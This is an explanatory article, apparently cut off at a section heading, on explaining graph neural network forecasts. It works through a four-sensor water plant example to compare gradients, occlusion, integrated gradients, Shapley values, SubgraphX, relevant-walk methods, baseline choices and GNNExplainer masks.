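# Explaining graph neural network predictions, and how far attention weights show which nodes drive a forecast

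## What does a graph neural network compute, and what would explain its forecast?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which consist of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. The nodes can be people, bank accounts, atoms or road junctions. Each node has features, which are numbers that describe it. The network computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining the node's data with its neighbours' data. It then uses that representation to predict something about the node, such as a category, a risk score or the next reading of a sensor. Engineers use GNNs to forecast traffic, air quality and energy use.

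A forecast for one sensor is hard to trace because it depends on data from many others, mixed over several rounds, and nobody can read the reasons off the model's learned weights. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, write that this opacity severely limits the use of GNNs where safety is at stake. Researchers have responded with dozens of methods that score nodes, edges or features by their part in a prediction. Some GNNs also compute attention weights, which are learned shares between 0 and 1 that set how much each neighbour's message counts when a node averages them. People often take a large weight on a neighbour as evidence that this neighbour drove the forecast, but whether it is depends on what the network computes and on what "drove" means.

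### Message passing in a plant with four sensors

In a small hypothetical water plant, a pump pushes water through a pipe into a tank, and the water leaves through an outlet. Four sensors measure the pressure at the pump, the flow in the pipe, the level of the tank and the flow at the outlet. As a graph, the plant is four nodes in a row, with edges connecting the pump to the pipe, the pipe to the tank and the tank to the outlet. On a scale from 0 to 10, the readings are 9, 6, 3 and 3.

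A very simple GNN layer replaces each node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbours' values. The tank gets (3 + 6 + 3)/3 = 4, the pipe gets (9 + 6 + 3)/3 = 6, and the outlet gets (3 + 3)/2 = 3. All nodes update at once, from the old values. So after one layer the tank's value depends on the pipe and the outlet but not on the pump, which is two edges away. A second layer averages the new values, which changes the tank's value to (4 + 6 + 3)/3 = 4.33. The pump now affects the tank because the pipe's new value includes the pump's pressure. If the pump's reading were 0 instead of 9, the tank's value would still be 4 after one layer, but it would be 3.33 instead of 4.33 after two.

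Real layers use learned functions in place of the plain average. Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, write the update of node *i* from layer *l* to layer *l* + 1 as

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \mathrm{Up}\Big(h_i^{(l)},\ \mathrm{Aggr}_{j \in N(i)}\big\{\mathrm{Msg}\big(h_i^{(l)},\, h_j^{(l)},\, e_{ji}\big)\big\}\Big)$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the node's current representation (usually a long list of numbers, not one), $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{ji}$ holds any data about the edge, such as the length of a pipe. The function Msg turns each neighbour's representation into a message. Aggr pools the messages in a way that ignores their order, for instance by adding them up, and Up merges the result with what the node already had. This step is message passing. Every node shares the same Msg and Up, whose weights come from training. In the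 plainest designs a message depends only on its sender. Other designs, graph attention among them, let it depend on the receiver too, so that the tank can take more from the pipe than from the outlet.

### The computation tree

The route that data take through the layers has a different shape from the map of the plant. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, describe it as a computation tree. The target node stands at the root, and below every node hang its neighbours and a copy of the node itself, one level for each layer. With the tank as target and two layers, there are three entries below the root:

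- the tank, which combines the tank, pipe and outlet readings
- the pipe, which combines the pump, pipe and tank readings
- the outlet, which combines the tank and outlet readings

The edge from pipe to tank occurs twice in this tree. In the first layer it carries the raw flow reading to the tank, which then passes it on to itself. In the second layer it carries the pipe's updated value. Shin and colleagues show the same thing in a network they trained on a synthetic graph of spreading infection, where an edge next to the target node occurs twice and an edge one step further out occurs once.

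Each reading's weight in the tank's value is the product of the shares along a path from that reading to the tank, added up over all such paths.

| Sensor | Reading | Weight after one layer | Weight after two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump pressure | 9 | 0 | 2/18 |
| Pipe flow | 6 | 6/18 | 4/18 |
| Tank level | 3 | 6/18 | 7/18 |
| Outlet flow | 3 | 6/18 | 5/18 |

The tank's own reading has a weight of 7/18 in its final value, but only 2/18 stays at the tank through both layers. The other 5/18 goes out to the pipe and the outlet in the first layer and comes back in the second. Bause, Moustafa and colleagues (2023), in *On the Two Sides of Redundancy in Graph Neural Networks*, treat this repetition as a defect of message passing, partly because it helps crowd out information from distant nodes. They also note that the trees can grow exponentially with depth. The tank's tree has 3 readings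 at the bottom with one layer, 8 with two and 21 with three, although the plant has only four sensors. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) gives this dependence on nodes several edges away as one reason GNNs are difficult to explain.

Explaining a trained network's forecast is harder than the table suggests. The weights in the table are fixed only because averaging is linear. A trained network applies a nonlinear function between layers, so the pump reading's influence on the tank's value changes with the other readings, and each forecast needs its own explanation.

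### From forecast to alarm

A forecasting network takes a window of past readings from each sensor. Rico, Barateiro and Oliveira (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks for Traffic Forecasting*, put the task as

$$\hat{X}_{t+1\,:\,t+N} = F\big(G,\ X_{t-M+1\,:\,t}\big)$$

A learned function *F* takes the graph *G* and the last *M* readings of all sensors, up to time *t*, and returns forecasts of the next *N* readings. The hat marks a forecast. In what Cini and colleagues call a time-then-space model, an encoder compresses each sensor's window into one vector, message passing mixes these vectors across the graph, and then a decoder turns each node's final vector into its forecast. Other designs mix neighbours' data at every time step, so their computation trees branch through time as well as through the plant.

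Training adjusts the weights to make the squared error of the forecasts small, averaged over sensors and time steps. If pump pressure helps predict the tank level, the network can use it, whether or not pressure physically affects the level. Cini and colleagues explicitly assume "predictive causality" in the sense of the economist Clive Granger, which means only that the past of one series improves the forecast of another.

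Many monitoring systems use the forecast to raise alarms. Engineers train the network on records of normal operation, so that its forecast estimates what the plant would do if nothing were wrong. When the next reading arrives, the system subtracts the forecast from it to get the forecast residual. It raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold, which engineers can set from the residuals of a quiet period. If the forecast for the tank is 4.3, the reading is 6.8 and the threshold is 1, the residual is 2.5 and the alarm goes off.

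Explaining why the network forecast 4.3 is different from explaining why the alarm went off. The reading of 6.8 did not exist when the network made its forecast, so no explanation of the forecast can include it. If the level sensor has just broken, the forecast is sound and the nodes behind it are healthy sensors, so an operator who inspects them will find no fault. If the pump's gauge is broken instead, a false pressure enters the network and makes the forecast for the tank wrong, and the alarm goes off at the tank although the tank is fine. An explanation of the forecast then leads the operator to the broken gauge.

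For a given reading *x* and forecast *x̂*, the residual is *x* − *x̂*, so changing a past input shifts the residual by the same amount as the forecast, in the opposite direction. Scores for past inputs therefore apply to the residual with their signs reversed. These scores don't cover the new reading, the threshold, or the comparison with normal operation that defines an alarm.

### What the model used, what convinces, and what happened

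Even a question about the forecast alone, "which nodes drove this?", can mean several things. Suppose a bypass valve with no sensor leaks water into the tank, the level rises above the forecast, and the alarm goes off. Suppose also that pressure and pipe flow always rose and fell together in the training data, and the pressure readings were less noisy, so the network learned to pass the pressure reading through the pipe's node and add almost none of the flow reading.

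The model used the tank's own history and the pump gauge. An operator would probably find the flow meter a more convincing explanation, since it sits just before the tank and measures the water going in. The bypass valve is causing the level to rise, but it is not a node in the graph, so no score over the nodes can identify it.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a paper on language models, defines the terms for the first two answers. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who mistakes one for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The operator who hears "flow meter" is in a similar position to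 the judge.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human labels of the right explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) takes the same position for GNNs, because a model may have picked up patterns that differ from what people expect, and an explanation should reflect the model.

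But nobody can look up a network's reasoning and compare. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, get around this by masking. An explanation *E* marks certain features and edges as important, and a function *t* sets the rest to zero. They take a node *u* together with slightly altered copies of it, call this set *K*, and count the explanation as faithful if

$$\frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{u' \in K} \big\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E, G_{u'})) \big\rVert_2 \le \delta$$

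for a very small δ, where *f* is the network and $G_{u'}$ is the part of the graph that feeds the prediction. In plain words, the marked parts alone should give nearly the same output as the whole input, and should go on doing so when the input changes a little. Agarwal and colleagues compare class probabilities, but the same formula could compare two forecasts of the tank level. It has an obvious loophole: an explanation that marks everything as important scores perfectly, since *t* then removes nothing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the general point that every such measure is a proxy with assumptions of its own, and that conclusions about faithfulness can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg would give up on a yes-or-no answer and ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and which inputs.

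A perfectly faithful explanation would still not reveal the leaking valve. High accuracy does not help either, because a model can be right on every example in a dataset without having learned the process that produced the answers (*AttributionLab*, 2023). In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two versions of Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among its inputs. One version breaks the correlations between inputs and stays true to the model, so it would give the flow meter a score near zero. The other keeps the correlations and stays true to the data, so it can credit the flow meter for the information that flow carries about pressure. Chen and colleagues think the right version depends on the application. Both versions use only the recorded data, which has no measurements of the valve itself.

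### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model. *Graph Learning* reserves the term for methods that do not use the model's internal parameters. Nerini and colleagues also include gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals. The wider definition suits a plant whose engineers own the model and can inspect its internals. A built-in explanation is part of the model's own computation. For example, some models must base their predictions on typical examples or recognisable concepts. Attention weights seem built-in too, because the network computes them while producing its forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim and testing it in the same way as any post-hoc method.

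An operator with an alarm needs an explanation of one forecast, which the literature calls a local or instance-level explanation. An engineer who has to approve the network for use wants a global one, for example whether the network depends on the pump gauge at all hours. Global methods for GNNs were mostly developed for classification. *GnnXemplar* (2025) gives one explanation for each class of nodes, and the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports only one global method, XGNN, which generates artificial graphs that push the model towards a chosen prediction. A tank level does not belong to a class, so neither method applies directly.

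Attribution scores can also be assigned to features, nodes or edges. If each of the four sensors supplies twelve past readings, a feature attribution consists of 48 scores. Summing the absolute values of each sensor's twelve scores gives a node attribution, which no longer shows which reading mattered. An edge attribution has one score for each link, or one for each direction of the link. Agarwal and colleagues mask only the target node's features, so in their scheme neighbours appear in an explanation only through edges.

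Inferring a node's importance from an edge is risky, however. In the two-layer average, the second-layer message from pipe to tank supplies 6/18 of the tank's final value, as much as any message could. Of that, 2/18 comes from the flow reading, 2/18 from pump pressure, and 2/18 from the tank's own level, returning through the pipe. The flow reading contributes another 2/18 of the final value outside that message, through the value the tank computed in the first layer.

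## How do gradients and node removal identify influential nodes?

At any moment, each input to a trained network has a slope, which is how fast the forecast would change if that reading rose a little. Unlike the fixed weights in the two-layer average, these slopes can change from one moment to the next. Engineers can compute the slopes, or replace a reading and run the network again. The methods below all build on one of these two operations.

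### Gradients

The gradient of a forecast *F* with respect to a reading $x_i$ is the partial derivative $\partial F / \partial x_i$ at the current readings. Software for training neural networks already computes derivatives, so one forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every reading of every sensor. Gradients therefore need the least computation of the methods, but they require access to the model's internals. They give a score for each reading, and engineers can pool these into a score per node. If the network also takes edge strengths as numerical inputs, the same backward pass gives a gradient for each edge.

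In the averaging network, the gradients are the weights from the earlier table, so the tank's own level ranks first with 7/18. Multiplying each gradient by its reading puts the pipe first with 1.33, followed by the tank with 1.17, the pump with 1 (9 × 2/18) and the outlet with 0.83. These products add up to the tank's value of 4.33. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a reading, whereas the product measures how much of the current value comes from that reading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point because people who work with linear models routinely inspect coefficients multiplied by feature values.

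Both versions fail where the forecast has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), which equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and stays at 1 after that. When *x* goes from 0 to 2, the output goes from 0 to 1, but the slope at *x* = 2 is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the change to *x*. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the same problem in recurrent networks, which are often used for time series and have memory units with gates that level off.

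### Occlusion

Occlusion avoids derivatives. It replaces a node's readings with a baseline value and records the change in the forecast:

$$O_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } b_i)$$

Node removal needs only the model's inputs and outputs. For a network with *n* sensors, it takes *n* + 1 evaluations, one with all the readings in place and one with each sensor's reading removed in turn. It scores nodes, or edges if engineers delete edges instead. In the averaging network, setting the pump reading to 0 lowers the tank's value by 1, so the pump scores 1. This score equals the pump's gradient times its reading only because averaging is linear.

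Suppose now that two gauges measure the same pump and both are neighbours of the flow meter. Each reads 1 when the pump is running and 0 when it is off. The network has learned to forecast full flow if at least one of them reads 1:

$$F = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1)$$

The pump is running, so both gauges read 1, and the baseline is 0. The readings sum to 2, and the forecast levels off at 1, so the gradient is 0 for each gauge. Occluding either gauge leaves the forecast at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1. Both methods therefore give each gauge a score of 0, even though the forecast depends only on these two gauges. Occluding both together lowers the forecast from 1 to 0.

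Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, object to deleting one edge at a time for a similar reason. In their example, a nitro group in a molecule contributes more as a whole than the sum of its edges' separate contributions. Their method divides the graph into clusters around well-connected nodes and then deletes whole clusters. That would help with the two gauges if they were in the same cluster, but the clusters depend on the shape of the graph, and two redundant sensors can be at opposite ends of a plant. Chen, Xia and colleagues also tested the method only on classifying whole graphs, not on forecasts for single nodes.

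### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve the problem of the flat slope by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the actual input. With baseline *x′* and input *x*, the integrated gradient of reading *i* is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the readings move together in a straight line from their baseline values to their real ones. Each of the two gauges reads α along the way, so the forecast is min(2α, 1). The forecast's slope with respect to either gauge is 1 until α reaches 1/2 and 0 after that, because the forecast levels off at 1. The integral of the slope is therefore 1/2, and each gauge scores 1/2.

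The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the forecast at the real readings and the forecast at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. It can also be used to check the computation, which approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Like the plain gradient method, integrated gradients need access to the model's gradients. They score readings, nodes or edges, depending on which inputs change along the path.

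They also tried the method on a graph network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers found that the network did not fully mix the features of atoms and pairs of atoms, so all atoms of one type with the same numbers and types of bonds contributed identically. The scores correctly reflected this behavior of the model, although a chemist would have considered it implausible.

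The straight line is only one possible path, however. If the first gauge rises to 1 before the second one moves, the first gets all the credit and the second gets none, and the scores still add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers later found counterexamples to the method's original uniqueness claims. They then offer four other sets of conditions, each of which identifies the method uniquely. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that this strengthens the case for the method, but points out that every such proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance.

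### Shapley values

Instead of choosing one order for the gauges, one can average over all orders. If the first gauge goes from 0 to 1 first, it raises the forecast by 1 and the second adds nothing. In the opposite order the second gauge gets the 1. The average is 1/2 each. This is the Shapley value, and for *n* nodes it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

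where *N* is the set of all nodes and *F*(*S*) is the forecast when the nodes in *S* have their real readings and all others have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the nodes in *S* come before node *i*. Shapley values are complete too, and like occlusion they need only inputs and outputs. The cost is the problem, because the formula uses every possible set of nodes. Four sensors have 16 sets, but 50 sensors have more than 10<sup>15</sup>. In practice people sample orders at random, at about *n* evaluations per order.

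Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *x*<sub>2</sub> = 3 and a baseline of 0 for both inputs. Along the straight path from the baseline to these values, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the smaller input, so integrated gradients give it the entire score of 1. Shapley values give each input 1/2, because the minimum stays at 0 until both inputs are raised. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

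### What the scores mean for redundant sensors

The opposite of the two-gauge case is a forecast equal to *x*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sub>2</sub>, where both readings are necessary. Both readings are again 1, and the baseline is 0.

| Method | min(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, 1): either is enough | *x*<sub>1</sub> × *x*<sub>2</sub>: both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
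| Occlusion, one at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

An occlusion score of 0 means that the forecast would not change if this one sensor were removed. A maintenance crew may want to know that, but it doesn't show that the network doesn't use the sensor. A score of 1/2 shows that the sensor contributes to the forecast, but not that the forecast would fall by half without it or whether the other sensor could replace it. Using the methods together can distinguish these cases. A score of 1/2 with an occlusion score of 0 suggests that the other sensor is a backup, while 1/2 with an occlusion score of 1 suggests that the two sensors only work as a pair.

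Redundant sensors also share credit, which lowers their individual scores. If ten gauges measured the pump and the network needed only one of them, integrated gradients and Shapley values would give each gauge 1/10, and an unrelated sensor with a score of 0.2 would rank above all ten. An engineer who knows which sensors measure the same thing should add up their scores or occlude them as a group.

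The scores can also shift abruptly when a gauge breaks, even though the network stays the same. Suppose the pump stops but the first gauge sticks at 1. The forecast is still full flow, and every method except the gradient now gives the first gauge a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The gradient has no single value at these readings because the forecast's slope changes there.

Even when two sensors in the plant are redundant, the network may use only one of them. In records where the two gauges always agree, a network that computes just *x*<sub>1</sub> makes the same forecasts as one that computes min(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, 1). For the first network, a score of 0 for the second gauge is correct. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise argues that if part of a pattern in a graph is enough for the right output, nobody should expect an explanation to contain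 the whole pattern.

### SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses Shapley values to score groups of nodes. Its method, SubgraphX, searches for the highest-scoring connected group below a chosen size. It treats the group as a single player in the Shapley formula and every other node as a separate player. The two gauges together would score 1 if an edge connected them.

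The number of possible groups is far too large to try them all, so SubgraphX searches a tree. At the root is the target node's computation graph, meaning every node close enough to affect the prediction. Each branch removes one node, and if the rest falls apart, only the largest piece remains. The search goes down the tree until the group is small enough, and then starts again from the root. At every step it selects the branch *a* with the largest

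$$Q(a) + \lambda R(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C(k)}}{1 + C(a)}$$

where *R*(*a*) is the Shapley score of the group that the branch leads to, *Q*(*a*) is the average score that earlier descents through this branch reached, *C*(*a*) is how often the search has taken it, and λ sets how much weight exploration gets. The second term shrinks with every visit, which steers the search towards branches it has rarely tried.

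Yuan and colleagues estimate each Shapley score from 100 random sets of other nodes, limited to those within message-passing range of the group. They run the model twice for each set, once with the group and once without. They consider up to 12 removals per step, so the first step alone can take 2,400 runs. On molecules with about 25 atoms, a full search took 78 seconds on average. Without the limit on range, it took 865 seconds and the explanations were no better, judged by how much deleting the marked part changed the prediction. Computing the Shapley values without sampling took more than 10 hours. A 78-second search might be fast enough to explain one alarm, but it is too slow to explain every forecast in a plant that takes readings every few seconds.

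Yuan and colleagues require each group of nodes to be connected because they find disconnected nodes hard to understand, which is an argument about plausibility. Under this requirement, two distant gauges can appear together only if the group includes a chain of nodes between them. For predictions about a single node, they also always leave the target's own features in place, so the scores can't show how much a forecast for the tank relies on the tank's own past.

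### Relevance along walks

None of these node scores shows the route by which a reading reached the target. Such a route is called a walk, and it consists of a sequence of nodes, one for each stage of the network, from an input reading to the final value. In the two-layer average, eight walks end at the tank, one for each reading at the bottom of its computation tree. Each walk contributes its reading multiplied by the shares along that walk.

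| Walk | Contribution to the tank's value |
|---|---|
| Pump → pipe → tank | 1.00 |
| Pipe → pipe → tank | 0.67 |
| Pipe → tank → tank | 0.67 |
| Tank → outlet → tank | 0.50 |
| Outlet → outlet → tank | 0.50 |
| Tank → pipe → tank | 0.33 |
| Tank → tank → tank | 0.33 |
| Outlet → tank → tank | 0.33 |

Adding up the walks' scores by their first node gives the same node scores as gradient times reading: 1.33 for the pipe, 1.17 for the tank, 1 for the pump and 0.83 for the outlet. The pump has the highest-scoring single walk but ranks third among the nodes, so which node is "most relevant" depends on whether one compares single walks or node totals.

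Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, extend this to trained networks with a method called GNN-LRP. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each of those amounts in turn until it reaches the inputs. For a standard graph convolutional network, the rule for one step is

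$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J}\sum_{j \in J} \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}\; R_{kL\ldots}$$

Here *J*, *K* and *L* are successive nodes on the walk, *j* and *k* are single neurons within *J* and *K*, $\lambda_{JK}$ is the strength of the edge, $h_j$ is the activation of *j*, and $w^{\wedge}_{jk}$ is the learned weight with its positive part enlarged by a factor γ. The rule divides the relevance of each neuron in *K* among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. In the plant, the pipe contributes 2 of the tank's 4.33 in the second layer. The pump contributes half of the pipe's value of 6 in the first layer, so the walk from the pump gets half of 2, which is 1. With γ = 0, the rule amounts to applying gradient times input layer by layer. Larger values of γ reduce gradient noise in deep networks.

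GNN-LRP needs full access to the model's weights and activations, as well as a rule suited to its architecture. Schnake and colleagues give rules for three types of network and suggest that others could extend the method to models of graphs that change over time, including many forecasting networks. The plain version takes one forward and one backward pass per walk, so the number of passes can grow exponentially with the network's depth, as the computation tree does.

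The growth is avoidable if one only wants the total for a group of nodes. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, sum over the nodes in the group at each layer before moving to the next, just as *ab* + *ac* becomes *a*(*b* + *c*). A single backward pass then gives the total for all walks that stay inside the group. In the example, four walks stay within the group formed by the pipe and the tank, and their total is 2.00.

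Finding the most relevant individual walks is harder. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) work backwards from the output and keep only the best route to it from each node in each layer. For instance, the tank's own reading returns to the tank by three routes, and the search would keep the one through the outlet and drop the other two. Each node in a trained network has many neurons, and this shortcut doesn't work when their contributions to a walk are added up, so the method averages over neurons when it compares routes. The result is an approximation whose accuracy they have not proved. It did well in their experiments when γ was at least 0.2, and poorly at γ = 0.

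They tested it on simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, with a four-layer network that predicted who would be infected after four steps. The true chain of infection was among the five highest-scoring walks 94% of the time. Finding the top walk took 0.14 seconds, whereas they estimate that scoring every walk would take more than 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or over 3,000 years. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) reports that an exact search for the longest path also recovered the true chain in a similar task. But the network might have predicted infections without using the true chain, for example by counting infected people nearby. In the first experiment, the network was right 82.5% of the time, against 83.1% for a predictor that knew the rules of the simulation. The network therefore probably used something close to the real chains, but its accuracy doesn't prove this.

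Sundararajan and colleagues criticise layer-wise relevance propagation because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. The objection is reasonable if an engineer wants to know which readings matter, but weaker if the engineer wants to know the route data takes through the network, because two networks with identical outputs can send the same data along different routes.

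### The choice of baseline

Except for the plain gradient, the methods that score readings by a change in the forecast all compare the real input with another input. In the averaging network, three reasonable ways of removing the pump reading give three different scores. Suppose the pump's average recorded pressure is 8.

| What replaces the reading of 9 | Tank's value | Pump's score |
|---|---|---|
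| Zero | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| The pump's mean, 8 | 4.22 | 0.11 |
| Nothing: the edge from pump to pipe is gone | 3.83 | 0.50 |

Replacing the pump's reading with zero compares today with a day when the pump has no pressure. If the mean is used instead, the comparison is with an average day, and the pump's score is small because today's reading of 9 is close to the mean of 8. If the mean were 9.5, the score would be negative. Deleting the edge removes the pump's reading, but it also makes the pipe average two readings instead of three. The remaining readings then get larger weights, and the score combines this change with the loss of the pump. Yuan and colleagues set features to zero and leave the edges unchanged because graphs are very sensitive to changes in their structure.

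For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces a prediction near zero, such as a black picture. A plant's sensor data has no obvious equivalent, since a pressure of 0 is informative. Engineers also often subtract each sensor's mean before feeding the data to the network, so that an input of zero represents the sensor's mean. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which also scores inputs by comparison with a reference, leaves open how to find a good reference from data.

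*GOAt* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) scores edges using the network's weights and activations. It writes the network's output as a sum of products and divides each product equally among its factors. If edges *A*, *B* and *C* are all present, for example, the term 10*ABC* gives each edge 10/3. The researchers note that the output can be nonzero even when every feature and edge is zero, because constants learned in training can activate neurons without any input. They therefore subtract the part of each score that comes from these neurons.

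Replacing a reading with a baseline value can also create a state that never occurs. A pump pressure of 0 with a pipe flow of 6 may not appear in the training data, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it handles real readings. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley values, which are computed from many combinations of real and baseline values.

The mean has the same weakness. If the pump runs half the time, each of the two redundant gauges has a mean of 0.5, which neither ever shows. The forecast at that baseline is min(0.5 + 0.5, 1) = 1, the same as when the pump is running. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then give both gauges 0 instead of 1/2, and even occluding both at once changes nothing. An engineer can avoid this by using real past records as baselines and averaging the scores. Half of the records have both gauges at 0 and half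 have both at 1, so each gauge's average score is 1/4. The two scores sum to 1/2, the difference between the current forecast of 1 and the average forecast of 1/2.

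## How do learned masks, substitute models and counterfactuals explain a prediction?

The scores described so far give one number for each sensor, walk or group, and an operator still has to decide how far down the list to look. Another family of methods, of which GNNExplainer is the best known, searches for a small part of the graph that is enough for the network to make the same prediction. Researchers built most of these methods for classification, so the network in the examples below predicts a class. A numerical forecast requires a different objective.

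### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, start from the target node's computation graph. Within it they look for a small subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the predicted class *Y*:

$$\max_{G_S} MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\ X = X_S)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the network gives one class a probability of 1 and highest when it gives all classes equal probability. *H*(*Y*) is constant because the network is already trained, so maximising the formula means finding the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty in the prediction when it is the network's only input.

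But the network could become certain of the wrong class. Suppose that, given the whole graph, it puts the chance that a pump is on at 70%. Subgraph A alone makes it 90% sure that the pump is on, and subgraph B alone makes it 95% sure that the pump is off. B leaves less entropy (0.29 bits against 0.47), so the formula prefers B even though B reverses the prediction. The version that Ying and colleagues optimise rewards agreement with the original class *ŷ* instead:

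$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\ X = X_c\big)$$

$P_\Phi$ is the probability that the trained network assigns to a class, $A_c$ is the matrix of edges in the computation graph, and $X_c$ holds the features of its nodes. *M* contains one adjustable number per edge. The function σ maps each number to the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The result is a soft mask, so in a simple network, an edge with a mask value of 0.3 passes on its message at 30% strength.

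The mask is soft because there are too many subgraphs to test each one. Even a computation graph with 30 edges has more than a billion subsets of edges. Fractional values let the software compute how the loss changes with each mask value and adjust all the values at once. The mathematical argument for this step assumes that the loss is convex, with a single valley. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate this assumption, but they found that the search usually ended in a good explanation.

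A mask that keeps every edge at full strength reproduces the prediction perfectly but doesn't show which edges matter. Ying and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the sum of the mask values, which keeps the explanation small, and a penalty on the entropy of each value, which pushes the values towards 0 or 1. The two gauges on one pump illustrate both penalties. Suppose the network's probability for "water is flowing" is min(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, 1), both gauges read 1, and each penalty has a weight of 0.1.

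| Mask values for the two gauges | Mismatch | Size penalty | Entropy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0 and 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The best masks keep one gauge and drop the other, and the objective is the same whichever gauge they keep. A different random start can therefore produce a different explanation of the same prediction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both assigned 1/2 to each gauge, so the operator could at least see that there were two.

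GNNExplainer also learns a mask *F* over features. Multiplying an unimportant feature by 0 is harmless, but so is multiplying an important feature whose value is already 0, such as the pressure of a stopped pump. Ying and colleagues solve this by filling the gap with a value *Z* drawn at random from the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

The mask *F* keeps the real value where *F* is 1 and substitutes a typical value where *F* is 0. The same *F* applies to all nodes in the explanation. If each sensor supplies twelve past readings, the mask can mark the latest reading as important for all the sensors in the explanation, but not for the pump alone.

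The software starts a new mask for each prediction and improves it over 100 to 300 steps. It then removes edges with low values and keeps the connected piece that contains the target. Each edge gets one value for the whole network, even though the edge from pipe to tank occurs twice in the tank's computation tree and carries different data each time.

### One network for many masks

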